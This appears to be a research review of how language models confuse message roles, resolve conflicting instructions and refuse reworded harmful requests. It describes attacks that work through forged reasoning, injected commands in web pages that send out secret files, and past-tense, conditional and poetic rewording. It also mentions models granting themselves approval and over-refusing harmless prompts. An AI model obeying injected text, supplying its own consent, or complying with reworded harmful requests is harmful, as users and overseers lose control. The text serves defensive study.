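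These experiments show that style dominates the directions that the probes read, but not that the model has lost the tag information. The tool tags had some effect, raising the tool score of user messages in Qwen3-30B from 4% to 20%, and the model may represent the true tag along other directions that style doesn't affect. The paper's headline claim that sounding like a role is indistinguishable from being one is stronger than the claim in its footnote, which is only that tags and style have overlapping projections. Training a probe on conversational text with randomly assigned tags would test whether the true tag is still readable.

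### Imitating the model's own reasoning

A model acts on the reasoning it writes. If it recognises that reasoning by style, it should give the same trust to an imitation in the user's message. Ye and colleagues tested this with the 313 forbidden requests of the StrongREJECT benchmark. For each request, another language model wrote a passage that imitated the target model's reasoning style and concluded that the request was allowed.

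Six OpenAI models had complied with 0–4% of plain requests and standard jailbreaks. The imitation raised compliance to about 60% on average, with rates above 80% for the gpt-oss models and o4-mini and 17–52% for the GPT-5 models. It also succeeded 74–92% of the time on three models from other developers. In an agent test, the imitation was placed in a web page beside a command to send out a secret file, and the attack succeeded 56–70% of the time. The command alone had succeeded at most 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%.

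The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Passages that justified compliance with an irrelevant fact, such as what the user was wearing, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible justifications. The researchers infer that the models treated the passage as a conclusion they had already reached, so they did not evaluate it as an outsider's claim. The models may instead have ignored the argument, regardless of who seemed to be making it, and responded to some other property of the text.

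Style affected the success rate. When the auxiliary model rewrote the passages in ordinary prose but kept the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. In tests of individual style features on gpt-oss-20b, normalising the clipped syntax cut success to 26%, and replacing one characteristic two-word phrase cut it to 42%. Changing the pronouns had little effect.

The probe scores changed along with these changes. On gpt-oss-20b, the imitations had an average reasoning score of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning and 29% for the rewritten versions. Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest scores to 90% in the group with the highest. However, those attempts include both original and rewritten passages. Anything else that the rewriting changed, such as how confident the passage sounds, could produce the same trend by lowering both the score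 and the success rate.

### Claiming to be the user

The agent experiment avoids much of this problem because the command never changes. Users have no uniform style to imitate, so Ye and colleagues varied the text around the command, using 212 templates. Some stated in plain words that the text came from the user or a tool, others used message headers from other models' chat formats, and 30 gave no sign of a role. The researchers hid the command and its surrounding text in a web page that gpt-oss-20b had to summarise, and they measured the user score on the words of the command alone.

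In 1,000 trials, the agent carried out the command 2% of the time in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. Templates that claimed to quote the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score. A plain-text claim therefore shifted the hidden states in the same direction as a genuine user tag.

The user score also predicted success in a regression that controlled for the role the template declared. Its coefficient was 6.0, so a rise of 0.1 in the score multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8 (e^0.6). The trials used one model, one command and ten web pages, so the exact coefficient may not apply elsewhere.

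The stated source of a text affects which claims models accept as well as which instructions they follow. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that nine models doing arithmetic accepted a wrong value more often when the text attributed it to a tool than when it came from a user. Acceptance also rose, but by less, when the user described having run a computation. Models may rely on tools more than users for facts, even though tools should have no authority to give instructions.

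Role confusion can also arise without an attacker. In a longer account of their work, Ye and colleagues cite reports of Claude models writing text that sounds like a user's command, then treating it as a real instruction in later turns. An agent that did this could supply its own approval for an action that needs a person's consent.

### Whether role confusion causes the obedience

Mogford (2026), in *Role confusion: Sounding like the cause is indistinguishable from being it*, asks whether the probes measure something the model acts on. He compares them to a thermometer, which can show that someone is ill but can't cure them by being cooled. He repeated the reasoning experiment on gpt-oss-20b with 16 harmful prompts and got results in the same direction as the original.

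He then steered the model along the probe's reasoning direction, and the success rate stayed about the same. Steering along a direction built from the difference between successful and refused attacks also had almost no effect. His steering was evidently too weak to change the outcome along any direction, so the first result doesn't count against the theory. Activation patching had a larger effect. Replacing the hidden states of the imitation with those of the rewritten version cut success from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size cut it just as much, so the result is not evidence about roles specifically.

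Mogford calls the question unresolved, though two of his observations are some evidence against the theory. About 95% of the difference between the hidden states of the original and rewritten passages lay outside the probe's role directions, and the reasoning score no longer predicted success among passages of the same style.

One of the paper's authors replied in the comments on Mogford's post that the probe's direction is a downstream measurement of the model's internal sense of role, and that steering along it need not work. He agreed that the reasoning experiment is hard to interpret, because rewriting a passage changes many things at once, and based the causal claim on the agent trials instead. His argument resembles the use of instrumental variables in economics. The template changes while the command stays fixed, and both the user score and the success rate change. To explain both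 changes, a hidden third factor would have to vary with real tags, vary with false claims about the source, and influence obedience. He argued that anything that did all this would be the role itself or a part of it.

The argument works only if templates affect obedience solely by changing the text's apparent role. But some of the templates with the lowest user scores look like records of tool calls, so a command inside one may appear to have been carried out already. That would be a reason not to carry it out again, whoever wrote it. One could count this as part of the role, but then the theory would amount to little more than the claim that models obey text that looks like an instruction to obey.

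*Steering role confusion* (Zhang, Lee and Park, August 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers presented the same command with a claim that it came from the user or from a tool, and used the average difference in hidden states as a steering direction. Adding this direction to the command's tokens in gpt-oss-20b raised attack success from almost zero to nearly 80%. Steering the other way lowered it to almost zero. They ran 50 trials at each steering strength. In an unsigned comment on the post, someone who appears to be one of the paper's authors mentions five people who reported that steering failed, but who had tried only the reasoning version.

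This is the best evidence that the internal change produced by claiming to be the user causes obedience, at least in gpt-oss-20b, but the same isn't true of every model. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) applied role probes to injected commands in two models. In gpt-oss-20b, successful attacks had higher user scores than failed ones at all 12 layers tested, and steering along the role direction changed the success rate. In Qwen3-30B, the user score did not predict success, and steering along the user direction at a comparable strength had no effect. Steering Qwen3-30B did have an effect when the direction was computed from injections the model had followed and injections it had resisted.

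Qwen3-30B is also among the four models in which Ye and colleagues found that style outweighs tags. Apparently, a model can represent a tool's text as a user's without that determining whether it obeys the text. Even in gpt-oss-20b, Russinovich found that the injected command usually looked more like tool output than the legitimate text beside it, so a higher user score predicts only a greater chance of success.

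### Misreading the source, ignoring it, or missing a known attack

Models may instead identify the source of a command correctly but give it the wrong priority. The agent trials are evidence against this for gpt-oss-20b. If the model had identified commands as coming from a tool and obeyed them anyway, commands with low user scores should often have succeeded, but they succeeded 2% of the time. This explanation is still possible for Qwen3-30B, where the user score doesn't predict whether a command succeeds.

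Other models sometimes detect a problem without acting on it. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) found internal signs of conflict between system and user instructions in Llama-3.1-8B, but the model did not reliably resolve the conflict in the system's favour. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) describes an experiment by Dong and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, which examined 634 agent turns in which a probe had detected an injection. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly noted the risk but took no defensive action, so a mistake about who was speaking cannot fully explain those cases.

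Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, studied the closely related distinction between a command to carry out and a command that is only data. In one version of a prompt, the user asked the model to do a calculation, and in the other, the user asked it to summarize a note containing that calculation. Both versions were entirely user text, so only the wording could separate them. Probes on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B distinguished the two kinds of command with an AUROC of about 0.92, meaning that a random example of one kind outscored a random example of the other about 92% of the time. After training the probes, the researchers reversed which kind of command went with quotation marks, so the probes could not have relied on punctuation.

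These models therefore represent the difference between instructions and data when the wording makes it plain. In Qwen, this information was readable at earlier layers than those where it had much influence. Swapping the component of the hidden state along this direction between a request for the weather and a request for a calculation never changed the model's choice of tool at layers 8 to 16, but changed 82–98% of choices at layers 18 to 22. The late effect is hard to attribute to role, because both requests were genuine and a component that encoded only role should have been about the same in both. By the late layers, the direction probably also reflects what the model is about to do.

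A model may also resist an injection because it recognises a familiar attack, without identifying the source of the text. Ye and colleagues think current defences mostly work this way. They cite models that scored nearly perfectly on fixed tests but that skilled human attackers still defeated almost every time. This gap shows that resistance generalises badly, but it could also arise if models identify the source only partially and unreliably.

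Gupta and Tembey, who work at the security company Operant AI, compared detectors on two newer models, and their results fit the idea of attack recognition. A probe trained to detect the presence of an injection separated failed attacks from harmless text better than it did successful ones, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.82 on Gemma 4. An adapted role probe, which measured how closely the injected text resembled a system message, did the opposite on Qwen3.6, with 0.63 for failed attacks and 0.82 for successful ones, but showed little difference on Gemma 4 (0.76 against 0.80).

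This pattern is consistent with models resisting attacks they recognise and obeying those that resemble a trusted source. But the successful and failed attacks also differed in wording. On Gemma 4, 234 of the 569 successes came from one recipe that adds a statement presenting the command as authoritative, and the role probe may have detected that statement.

The forged-reasoning attack has since become much less effective. Ye and colleagues reported in June 2026 that the leading closed models now mostly resist it, apparently because they have learned to treat text that sounds like their own reasoning as unreliable. They warn that a model that cannot tell its real reasoning from an imitation has to treat both as unreliable, which makes its written reasoning a poorer guide to what it will do. They predict this effect but do not measure it. They also note that the reasoning role is less clearly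 separable in most other models than in gpt-oss-20b, the only model on which they tested whether confusion predicts success.

### Defences that mark the source more firmly

Role embeddings mark every token, whereas a role tag appears only at the start of a message. The software adds a vector for the role to each token's vector, much as many models add one for its position. ASIDE, a related design that Russinovich describes, rotates the vectors of data tokens into a separate subspace. An attacker who controls only the wording cannot remove such a mark, but the later layers still have to learn to use it, and style could outweigh it as it outweighs tags. Ye and colleagues suggest using role probes to check whether a defence has changed how a model represents roles.

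Another approach, SecAlign, fine-tunes a model to prefer answers that ignore injected commands. Russinovich compared it with his own defence, CounterSteer, which subtracts a fixed direction from the hidden states of all tool output. On gpt-oss-20b, an automated attacker that rewrote its injections over six rounds succeeded 67% of the time against the undefended model, 16% against SecAlign and 17.5% against CounterSteer. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text with extra tokens in the prompt, only reduced the rate to 58.5%.

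Neither result proves that the model got better at identifying sources. CounterSteer's direction is based mainly on whether the model obeyed, and only the gpt-oss-20b version adds a role direction. Training can teach models shortcuts. Ye and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which models fine-tuned to separate roles learned to rely on cues such as position. The effect of hidden-state edits may also depend on the setting. Yu and colleagues found that directions that worked for one source of text, such as Slack messages, transferred poorly to others.

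CounterSteer was much weaker against attacks that leave the agent's tool call in place and change one of its arguments, such as the recipient of an email. A search over wordings succeeded on 13 of 18 test cases. SecAlign was the only defence that withstood the search, but the search used families of wording from SecAlign's own training data, so the model may have recognised them. In these attacks, Russinovich's probes could not predict from the injected text whether the model would adopt the false value (AUROC 0.53), but they could once the model was writing the argument (0.82–0.90). Labelling the text as data may be of limited help, because agents often have to take the values they use from data.

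## How models choose between conflicting instructions

Even a model that identifies the source of every instruction needs a rule for resolving conflicts between them. Suppose a developer uses the system prompt to tell a model to answer in English, and the user asks for French. Under the instruction hierarchy, the model should follow the system prompt, because developers use it to set limits that users shouldn't be able to remove.

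### Training the hierarchy into a model

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes the first well-known attempt, by OpenAI researchers, to train models to prioritize instructions by their source. It compares existing models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and proposes that system messages should outrank user messages, which should outrank third-party content such as web pages. A model should still follow a lower-priority instruction if it is compatible with the higher ones. For example, a car-sales chatbot should obey a user who asks it to speak Spanish, but not one who orders it to sell a car for a dollar.

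Wallace and colleagues generated separate training examples for compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy. They trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For most conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-priority one. In one example, the system message is an instruction to list the main verbs in a sentence, and the sentence is an instruction to output a greeting. The correct answer is a list of the verbs. For web pages, they simplified the rule and trained the model to ignore every instruction it found while browsing.

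They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo with and without these examples. The examples improved resistance to attack on every main test, by up to 63%, with little effect on general ability. Resistance also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack they had left out of training, including jailbreaks. But the model more often refused harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, and harmless questions about its system prompt.

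Wallace and colleagues concluded that the model had internalised the hierarchy. The jailbreak test is weak evidence for this, because they put the jailbreaks in the system message, which has the highest priority. Learning only to rank the system message above the user's would not have made the model more likely to refuse them. The result fits better with a model that had learned to recognise text that looks like an attack, which would also explain the extra refusals of harmless prompts.

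### Conflicts that a program can score

Harmless conflicts avoid some of this ambiguity. If the system prompt asks for lower case and the user asks for capitals, neither instruction gives the model a reason to refuse. A program can also check which instruction the model followed, so the result doesn't depend on a judge model.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, used six such conflicts:

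- English or French
- all capitals or all lower case
- at least 300 words or fewer than 50
- at least ten sentences or fewer than five
- including two keywords or avoiding them
- using the word "like" at least five times or fewer than twice

Each pair of constraints was combined with 100 everyday tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan. One constraint went in the system message, and the other went in the user message with the task. Each constraint was tried in both positions, for a total of 1,200 prompts.

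The table shows how often models satisfied a single constraint when nothing conflicted with it, and how often they satisfied only the higher-priority constraint in three versions of the conflict. In the "emphasised" version, the system message included an instruction to always follow its constraint. In the "labelled" version, the prompt numbered the constraints, and the user message stated which one took priority.

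| Model | No conflict | Plain conflict | Emphasised | Labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% | 75.1% |

The last column suggests that most of these models could rank one constraint above another when the prompt made the ranking explicit. They lacked a strong tendency to rank the system message higher.

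Some apparent disobedience may also be a reasonable reading of the prompt. A developer who asks for at least 300 words could be setting a default that users may change, much as Wallace and colleagues' car-sales chatbot may switch to Spanish. The gains from emphasis are consistent with this, at least for the larger models. But the language constraint already ruled out any other language, so not every system message can be read as a default.

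A model may also obey the system by accident. Imagine one that always writes in English. It will satisfy the system's constraint whenever the system asks for English, which is half the time, without paying any attention to priority. Geng and colleagues therefore used two measures:

priority adherence = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

constraint bias = (R_a − R_b) / (R_a + R_b)

R₁ is the share of answers that satisfy only the higher-priority constraint, and R₂ is the share that satisfy only the lower-priority one. R_a and R_b are the shares that satisfy only constraint a or only constraint b when both appear in the user message without a ranking. The imaginary model's bias of 1 towards English shows that its priority adherence of 0.5 reflects a preference for English rather than partial obedience.

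Real models had strong biases too, often above 0.5 in size. All six tended to write in lower case, use more sentences, and leave keywords out. They differed on word count, with Qwen favouring short answers and Llama-3.1-8B long ones. Researchers who placed each constraint in only one position would have mistaken these biases for obedience or disobedience.

Models rarely mentioned that their instructions conflicted. The rate ranged from 0.1% of answers for Qwen to 20.3% for Llama-3.1-70B, and mentioning the conflict didn't guarantee that a model followed the system's constraint. When Llama-3.1-70B mentioned the conflict, it followed only the system's constraint 30.7% of the time and only the user's 37.7%. GPT-4o mentioned the conflict in 12.0% of answers and almost never followed only the user's constraint in those, which Geng and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's hierarchy training. But about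 half of those answers satisfied neither constraint.

### Losses that occur before any conflict

A model can also score low on conflicting instructions because it handles multiple messages badly. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures this separately with 3,538 examples across nine tasks, which cover formatting rules, language work such as extracting verbs, guarding a password, and using tool results. The reference version puts all the instructions in one user message, the aligned version spreads compatible instructions over several sources, and the conflict version adds a lower-priority instruction that contradicts a higher-priority one.

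GPT-4o averaged 91.9 on the reference version, 91.0 on the aligned version, which only spread the instructions out, and 70.0 on the version where they conflicted. Llama-3.1-70B scored 92.3, 78.8 and 14.0 on the same three versions. The best open-weight model on the conflicting version, Qwen-2-72B, scored 47.8.

The score measures how well the model does the higher-priority task, so doing the other task, or both, lowers it. Llama-3.1-70B's score on verb extraction fell from 89.1 to 0 when the user's text contained a different request, such as one for a translation. This suggests that the model treated the user's request as its task, because if the request had only interfered with the extraction, the model would still have extracted some verbs.

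### Authority expressed in ordinary language

Geng and colleagues added a comparison with social authority to the version of their paper published in 2026, and reported that social authority influenced models more than the system and user roles did. They put both conflicting constraints in the user message and attributed one to a chief executive and the other to an intern, one to the journal *Nature* and the other to a personal blog, or one to a majority of professionals and the other to a minority. They suggest that models learn deference to rank, expertise and consensus from pretraining text, and that later training on roles is too weak to outweigh it.

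In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three open-weight models followed the higher-status constraint 31–61% of the time, but followed a system constraint over a user's only 4–18% of the time.

This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of status. If the order of the constraints had no effect, a model that ignored status would still satisfy the higher-status constraint in about half of the answers that satisfied exactly one. Rates of 31–61% are not far from that. Most of the gap may therefore come from how rarely models follow the system constraint when the user contradicts it. The rate at which models followed the lower-status constraint would show how much status contributes.

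Better evidence comes from an earlier study of Llama-3.1-8B with the same first author, Zeng. It calculates how much each constraint's text contributes, through attention, to the model's score for the first word of its answer. The majority's constraint contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71% of prompts, but the system's constraint contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5%.

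### Whether the system message carries any authority

In *Control Illusion*, the system's constraint always came first, and the user's constraint came later, next to the task. A model that simply favours recent instructions would appear to defy the system. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, controlled for this by also putting both constraints in the user message, in the same order. Their measure is

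system authority = C − D

where C is how often the model obeys the system's constraint over the user's, and D is how often it obeys the same constraint when it is only the first of two in a user message. A positive value means that moving an instruction to the system message makes the model more likely to follow it.

One study tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible constraints on language, format, vocabulary, tone, grammar and content, using 50 tasks and several wordings. Every model followed single constraints at least 94% of the time. When constraints conflicted, the models followed the system instruction between 10% and 96% of the time, and they fell into three groups.

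| Pattern | Model | System authority |
|---|---|---|
| System message adds authority | Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 |
| | gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| | Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 |
| Little or no effect | Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 |
| | Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 |
| System message reduces obedience | Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 |

Recency can't fully explain the Llama models' failures, because they would have obeyed the same instruction more often if the user had given it first. Gemma-3-27B is a useful check on the measure because its chat template has no system role and puts the system's text in the user's turn. Its score should therefore be close to zero, and it is. The model also commented on the contradiction in 34.3% of its answers, far more often than most of the other models, without favouring either side. In the Gemma 4 family, authority increased with model size, but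 the 70-billion-parameter Llama did about as badly as the small one.

Wording affected the groups differently. When the user's message told the model to disregard earlier instructions, the two Llamas followed the system prompt at most 2% of the time. The three models in the first group showed no comparable drop. Stating in the system prompt that it had authority raised obedience to it by 27 percentage points in gpt-oss-20b and had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B.

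### Predicting and changing which side wins

Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction in only a tenth of conflicts. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on its hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything, to predict which instruction it would follow. The best probe reached 97% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes.

Much of that is predictable without looking inside the model, because some constraints nearly always win. A classifier that knew only which constraints were in conflict, how the prompt worded them and which side had which constraint reached 80% accuracy, so the hidden state adds 17 percentage points. The paper reports similar accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B (95%) and gpt-oss-20b (93%), but those figures come from tokens the models had already generated, so the probes may partly have been detecting the answer itself.

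The probes also seem to detect something narrower than whether the system instruction wins. Probes trained on one category of conflict and tested on another averaged 50% in Qwen, which is chance, and 56% in gpt-oss-20b.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then tried steering to change which instruction Llama-3.1-8B followed in four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". They trained a probe on each conflict, averaged the four resulting directions and added the average to the hidden states at layer 12. Among coherent answers, the share that obeyed the system instruction rose from 13.2% to 53.0%. With a different direction, 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops, yet the checking program still counted 27.6% as obeying the system instruction.

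How well a direction predicted the outcome was a poor guide to how much it would raise obedience. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised obedience only to 0.156.

Zeng's earlier attempt on the same model had a different result. The steering direction was the average hidden state in conflicts between a majority and a minority minus the average in conflicts between system and user. Zeng hoped this would give the system's instructions some of the influence of social consensus. In one case, the system asked for at least ten uses of the word "like" and the user asked for fewer than two. Steering produced 20 uses, so it seemed to favor the system. But when the system asked for fewer than two and the user asked for at least ten, steering produced more than 300.

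Zeng concludes that steering strengthened compliance with whichever instruction the model already favoured, rather than restoring the system's authority. The evidence is a handful of examples, some barely coherent, and steering in random directions also had effects. The chosen direction was also unlikely to restore that authority, because it contrasts two kinds of conflict rather than following one instruction with following the other.

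Swapping the constraints between the system and user messages is equally useful for interpreting the later experiment. For lists and opening words, steering increased obedience to the system message whichever constraint it contained, as a direction for priority should. For JSON, steering worked only one way. Obedience reached 85% when the system message required plain text and the user message required JSON, but stayed near zero when the roles were reversed. A push towards plain text would explain that equally well. Verb tense showed the same asymmetry, although the program that checked the tense sometimes counted the future as the present. So the direction appears to contain some information about priority, mixed with preferences for particular kinds of output.

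Zeng, Lee and colleagues told the software which words belonged to which constraint, so they did not need to search for such a direction. At the attention components where the user's constraint had more influence, they multiplied the information from the system's constraint by 3.5 and that from the user's by 0.25. Three models of 7 to 70 billion parameters then obeyed the system's constraint 70–92% of the time, up from under 18%. This effect is much larger, but it is little evidence of how models represent priority, because the researchers supplied the ranking. They could also reverse it, making models follow a higher-status constraint only 8–23% of the time.

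### Newer models

Many of the models in these experiments are small or old. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 configurations of newer models on 2,323 conflicts. Some were between a system prompt and a user, and others were between a user's request and an instruction in a tool's output. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% for Qwen 3 235B to 97.8% for GPT-5.4, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model.

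The average score was 84.6% on conflicts between system and user instructions and 69.6% on conflicts between user and tool instructions. A model that handles one kind of conflict well can still handle the other poorly. Grok 4.20 obeyed the system over the user 92.7% of the time but resisted instructions from tools only 61.2% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every instruction from a tool and scored 93.1% on conflicts between system and user.

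On matched requests, average obedience still rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system prompt stated its rule more firmly, with clauses that closed loopholes and told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. Some failures may therefore reflect uncertainty about whether the user was allowed to change the rule, as with the older models. Explicit warnings about tool output helped less, raising the average from 63.4% to 76.2%.

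The best models now resolve most simple conflicts correctly, so the low rates in *Control Illusion* do not describe them fairly. But the tasks had a single user turn and used fixed templates for the injected instructions, which makes them an easier test than an attacker who adapts to the model.

### Whether results about formatting apply to safety

A formatting conflict isolates the effect of priority because the model has no other reason to prefer one instruction, whereas a safety conflict introduces other reasons. If a user asks for something harmful, a model may refuse because the system prompt forbids it, because it was trained to refuse such requests from anyone, or because the request resembles a known attack. A model could therefore refuse despite ranking instructions badly, or rank them well and still comply because it didn't recognise the harm.

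The benchmarks suggest that models can handle conflicts over safety better than conflicts over formatting. In McCauley and colleagues' tests of instructions from tools, models preserved the user's formatting requirements only 49.8% of the time on average, but protected information from disclosure 80.3% of the time and avoided unauthorised actions 77.7% of the time. McCauley and colleagues say they cannot rule out that developers trained specifically against leaks and dangerous actions. If so, a formatting test would underestimate how safe a model is. But Grok 4.20 did slightly worse on disclosure (46.7%) than on formatting (52.8%), and in conflicts between system and user, the average scores for disclosure and formatting were almost equal.

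In IHEval, the gap between scores on formatting conflicts and scores on attacks depends on the model. GPT-4o scored 49.5 on single-turn formatting conflicts and 91.2 when an attacker tried to make it grant access without the password. Qwen-2-72B scored about the same on both, at 35.8 and 36.8. Zhang and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's lead on conflicts to OpenAI's hierarchy training, which included attacks on system prompts.

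Training can improve how a model handles one kind of conflict while worsening how it handles another. Zeng and colleagues used IHEval's conflicts to compare their method with models that other researchers had trained to obey system prompts. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on examples raised its password score from 11.0 to 61.2, but its formatting score only from 17.5 to 24.9. A second stage, which trained the model on preferences, raised the formatting score to 53.3 but cut the password score to 20.7. The second stage improved both scores in Llama-3.1-8B. A developer who tested only formatting conflicts would have missed the drop in Qwen's password score.

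Even the password tasks contain no harmful request, so they test security but not whether a model recognizes harm. Balp-Straffon and colleagues leave open whether the internal signals they found also operate in safety conflicts. Their probes failed to transfer between categories of harmless conflict, which is a reason to doubt that the signals do. A direct test would use matched prompts in which the system message forbids a topic and the user asks about it, with a harmless topic in one version and a harmful one in the other. Moving the prohibition from the system message to the user message would show how much its source matters in each case.

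## How wording and style change whether a model refuses

Rewording a harmful request can lead a model to comply when it would otherwise refuse, even if no instructions conflict. A model that refuses because of a request's meaning should do so in any tense, tone or genre, whereas one that relies on resemblance to requests in its safety training should refuse unfamiliar forms less reliably, as the hypothesis of mismatched generalisation predicts. Testing this requires changing a request's form without changing its meaning, which is hard.

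### Tense and grammatical mood

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, reworded 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. With GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests and 57% of the past-tense questions on the first attempt. Within 20 rewordings, it complied at least once for 88% of the requests, or 65% according to a second judge. Questions about the future reached 61% with the first judge. They suggest that safety training may include more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat questions about history as harmless.

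Their manipulation changes two things at once, because a command in the present becomes a question about the past. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, separated the two. They used the same set of 100 harmful requests, along with 100 harmless ones on similar topics, all phrased as commands. A language model then rewrote each request in seven other forms. "Explain how to bake bread", for example, could become:

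- a question in the present, past or future tense
- a passive question ("How is bread baked?")
- a declarative sentence ("I would like to know how to bake bread")
- a conditional ("If someone wanted to bake bread, how would they do it?")
- a nominalised request, which replaces the verb with a noun ("the process of baking bread")

Sixteen open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered each prompt ten times. In all of them, requests phrased as conditionals were the most successful at eliciting harmful answers. Compared with phrasing the request as a command, the conditional raised the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer by 15 percentage points in Tulu-3 70B, the least affected model, and by 71 in Apertus 8B, the most affected. In three of the eight model families, the larger model was more sensitive to form than the smaller one. The success of conditionals is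 evidence against the idea that safety training concentrates on hypothetical requests.

Klerings and colleagues studied a smaller model, Gemma-2 2B, in more detail. The table shows how often it refused each form, based on one answer per prompt.

| Form | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 100% | 25% |
| Declarative | 98% | 30% |
| Passive question | 90% | 8% |
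| Present question | 89% | 16% |
| Future question | 88% | 16% |
| Past question | 83% | 17% |
| Nominalised | 79% | 13% |
| Conditional | 76% | 8% |

Changing commands to present-tense questions let 11 harmful requests through, and changing those questions to the past tense let through six more. So most of the effect of past-tense questions on this model came from the question form.

The two grammatical forms that look safest also cause the most over-refusal. In signal detection terms, declaratives have a d′ of 2.58 and a c of −0.76, while conditionals have a d′ of 2.11 and a c of 0.35. With 100 prompts of each kind, the difference in d′ could be chance, but the difference in c is too large for that. Grammatical form clearly changes how ready the model is to refuse (c), and it may also change how well its refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones (d′).

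### An internal feature linked to commands

To find out what causes this, Klerings and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state down into a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. They looked in the early layers for features that are more active in commands than in conditionals and that strengthen the model's internal refusal signal when amplified. The feature they examined most closely was automatically labeled as responding to imperative verbs and commands.

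Amplifying this feature made Gemma-2 2B refuse all 97 harmful prompts it had complied with across the seven other forms. Steering with three randomly chosen features at the same strength produced refusals 18% of the time on average, so disturbing the model explains some, but not most, of the effect. Features with similar labels produced refusals 97% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B and 98% in Llama-3.1-8B.

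The comparison with random features is weaker than it looks because the researchers chose the command feature for strengthening the refusal signal and tuned the steering strength to it. A fairer control would use features that also strengthen the signal but are unrelated to grammar. The label "command" may also be too narrow. The model refused 98% of harmful declarative requests, which contain no command, so the feature may respond to how directly someone asks.

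Klerings and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on a combination of apparent harm and command-like form. Amplifying the feature made the model refuse only 49–66% of the harmless requests it had answered before, depending on the form, and those requests were designed to resemble harmful ones. Without steering, three larger models refused at most 1% of plainly harmless commands. Suppressing the feature in harmful commands removed 23% of refusals, but only 8% of the commands got a harmful answer.

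They also trained probes to detect harm in commands and tested them on the other grammatical forms. Accuracy was about 70% for every form, which they take as evidence that the models recognise harm regardless of grammar. But 70% is not high, since guessing would give 50%.

### Tracing the effect to training data

Post-training data is a plausible source of the bias. Klerings and colleagues found that 59–87% of user prompts in three public datasets ended in a command rather than a question, depending on the dataset and training stage. But the safety examples for two of the model families were more evenly balanced, so a shortage of harmful questions cannot be the whole explanation.

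A training experiment provides more direct evidence. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model three times: once with no safety examples, once with safety examples phrased only as commands, and once with safety examples in mixed forms. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got at least one harmful answer in ten attempts.

| Form of test request | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
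|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Declarative | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Past question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |

Safety training on requests phrased as commands eliminated harmful answers to commands but barely affected harmful answers to conditionals. Training on a mix of forms fixed the problem with conditionals without reducing general ability, but harmful answers to commands rose from 0% to 23%, probably because fewer of the safety examples were commands. When the number of examples is fixed, covering more of the forms users might choose leaves fewer examples of each.

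Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests written in the past tense. When these examples made up 5% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%, but refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%.

### Poetry

Rewriting a request as verse changes much more than its grammar. For *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each ending with a harmful request, and gave them to 25 models from nine developers. On average, 62% of the answers were unsafe, ranging from 0% for GPT-5 nano to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper reports no results for prose versions of these requests, so it is unclear how much the verse contributed.

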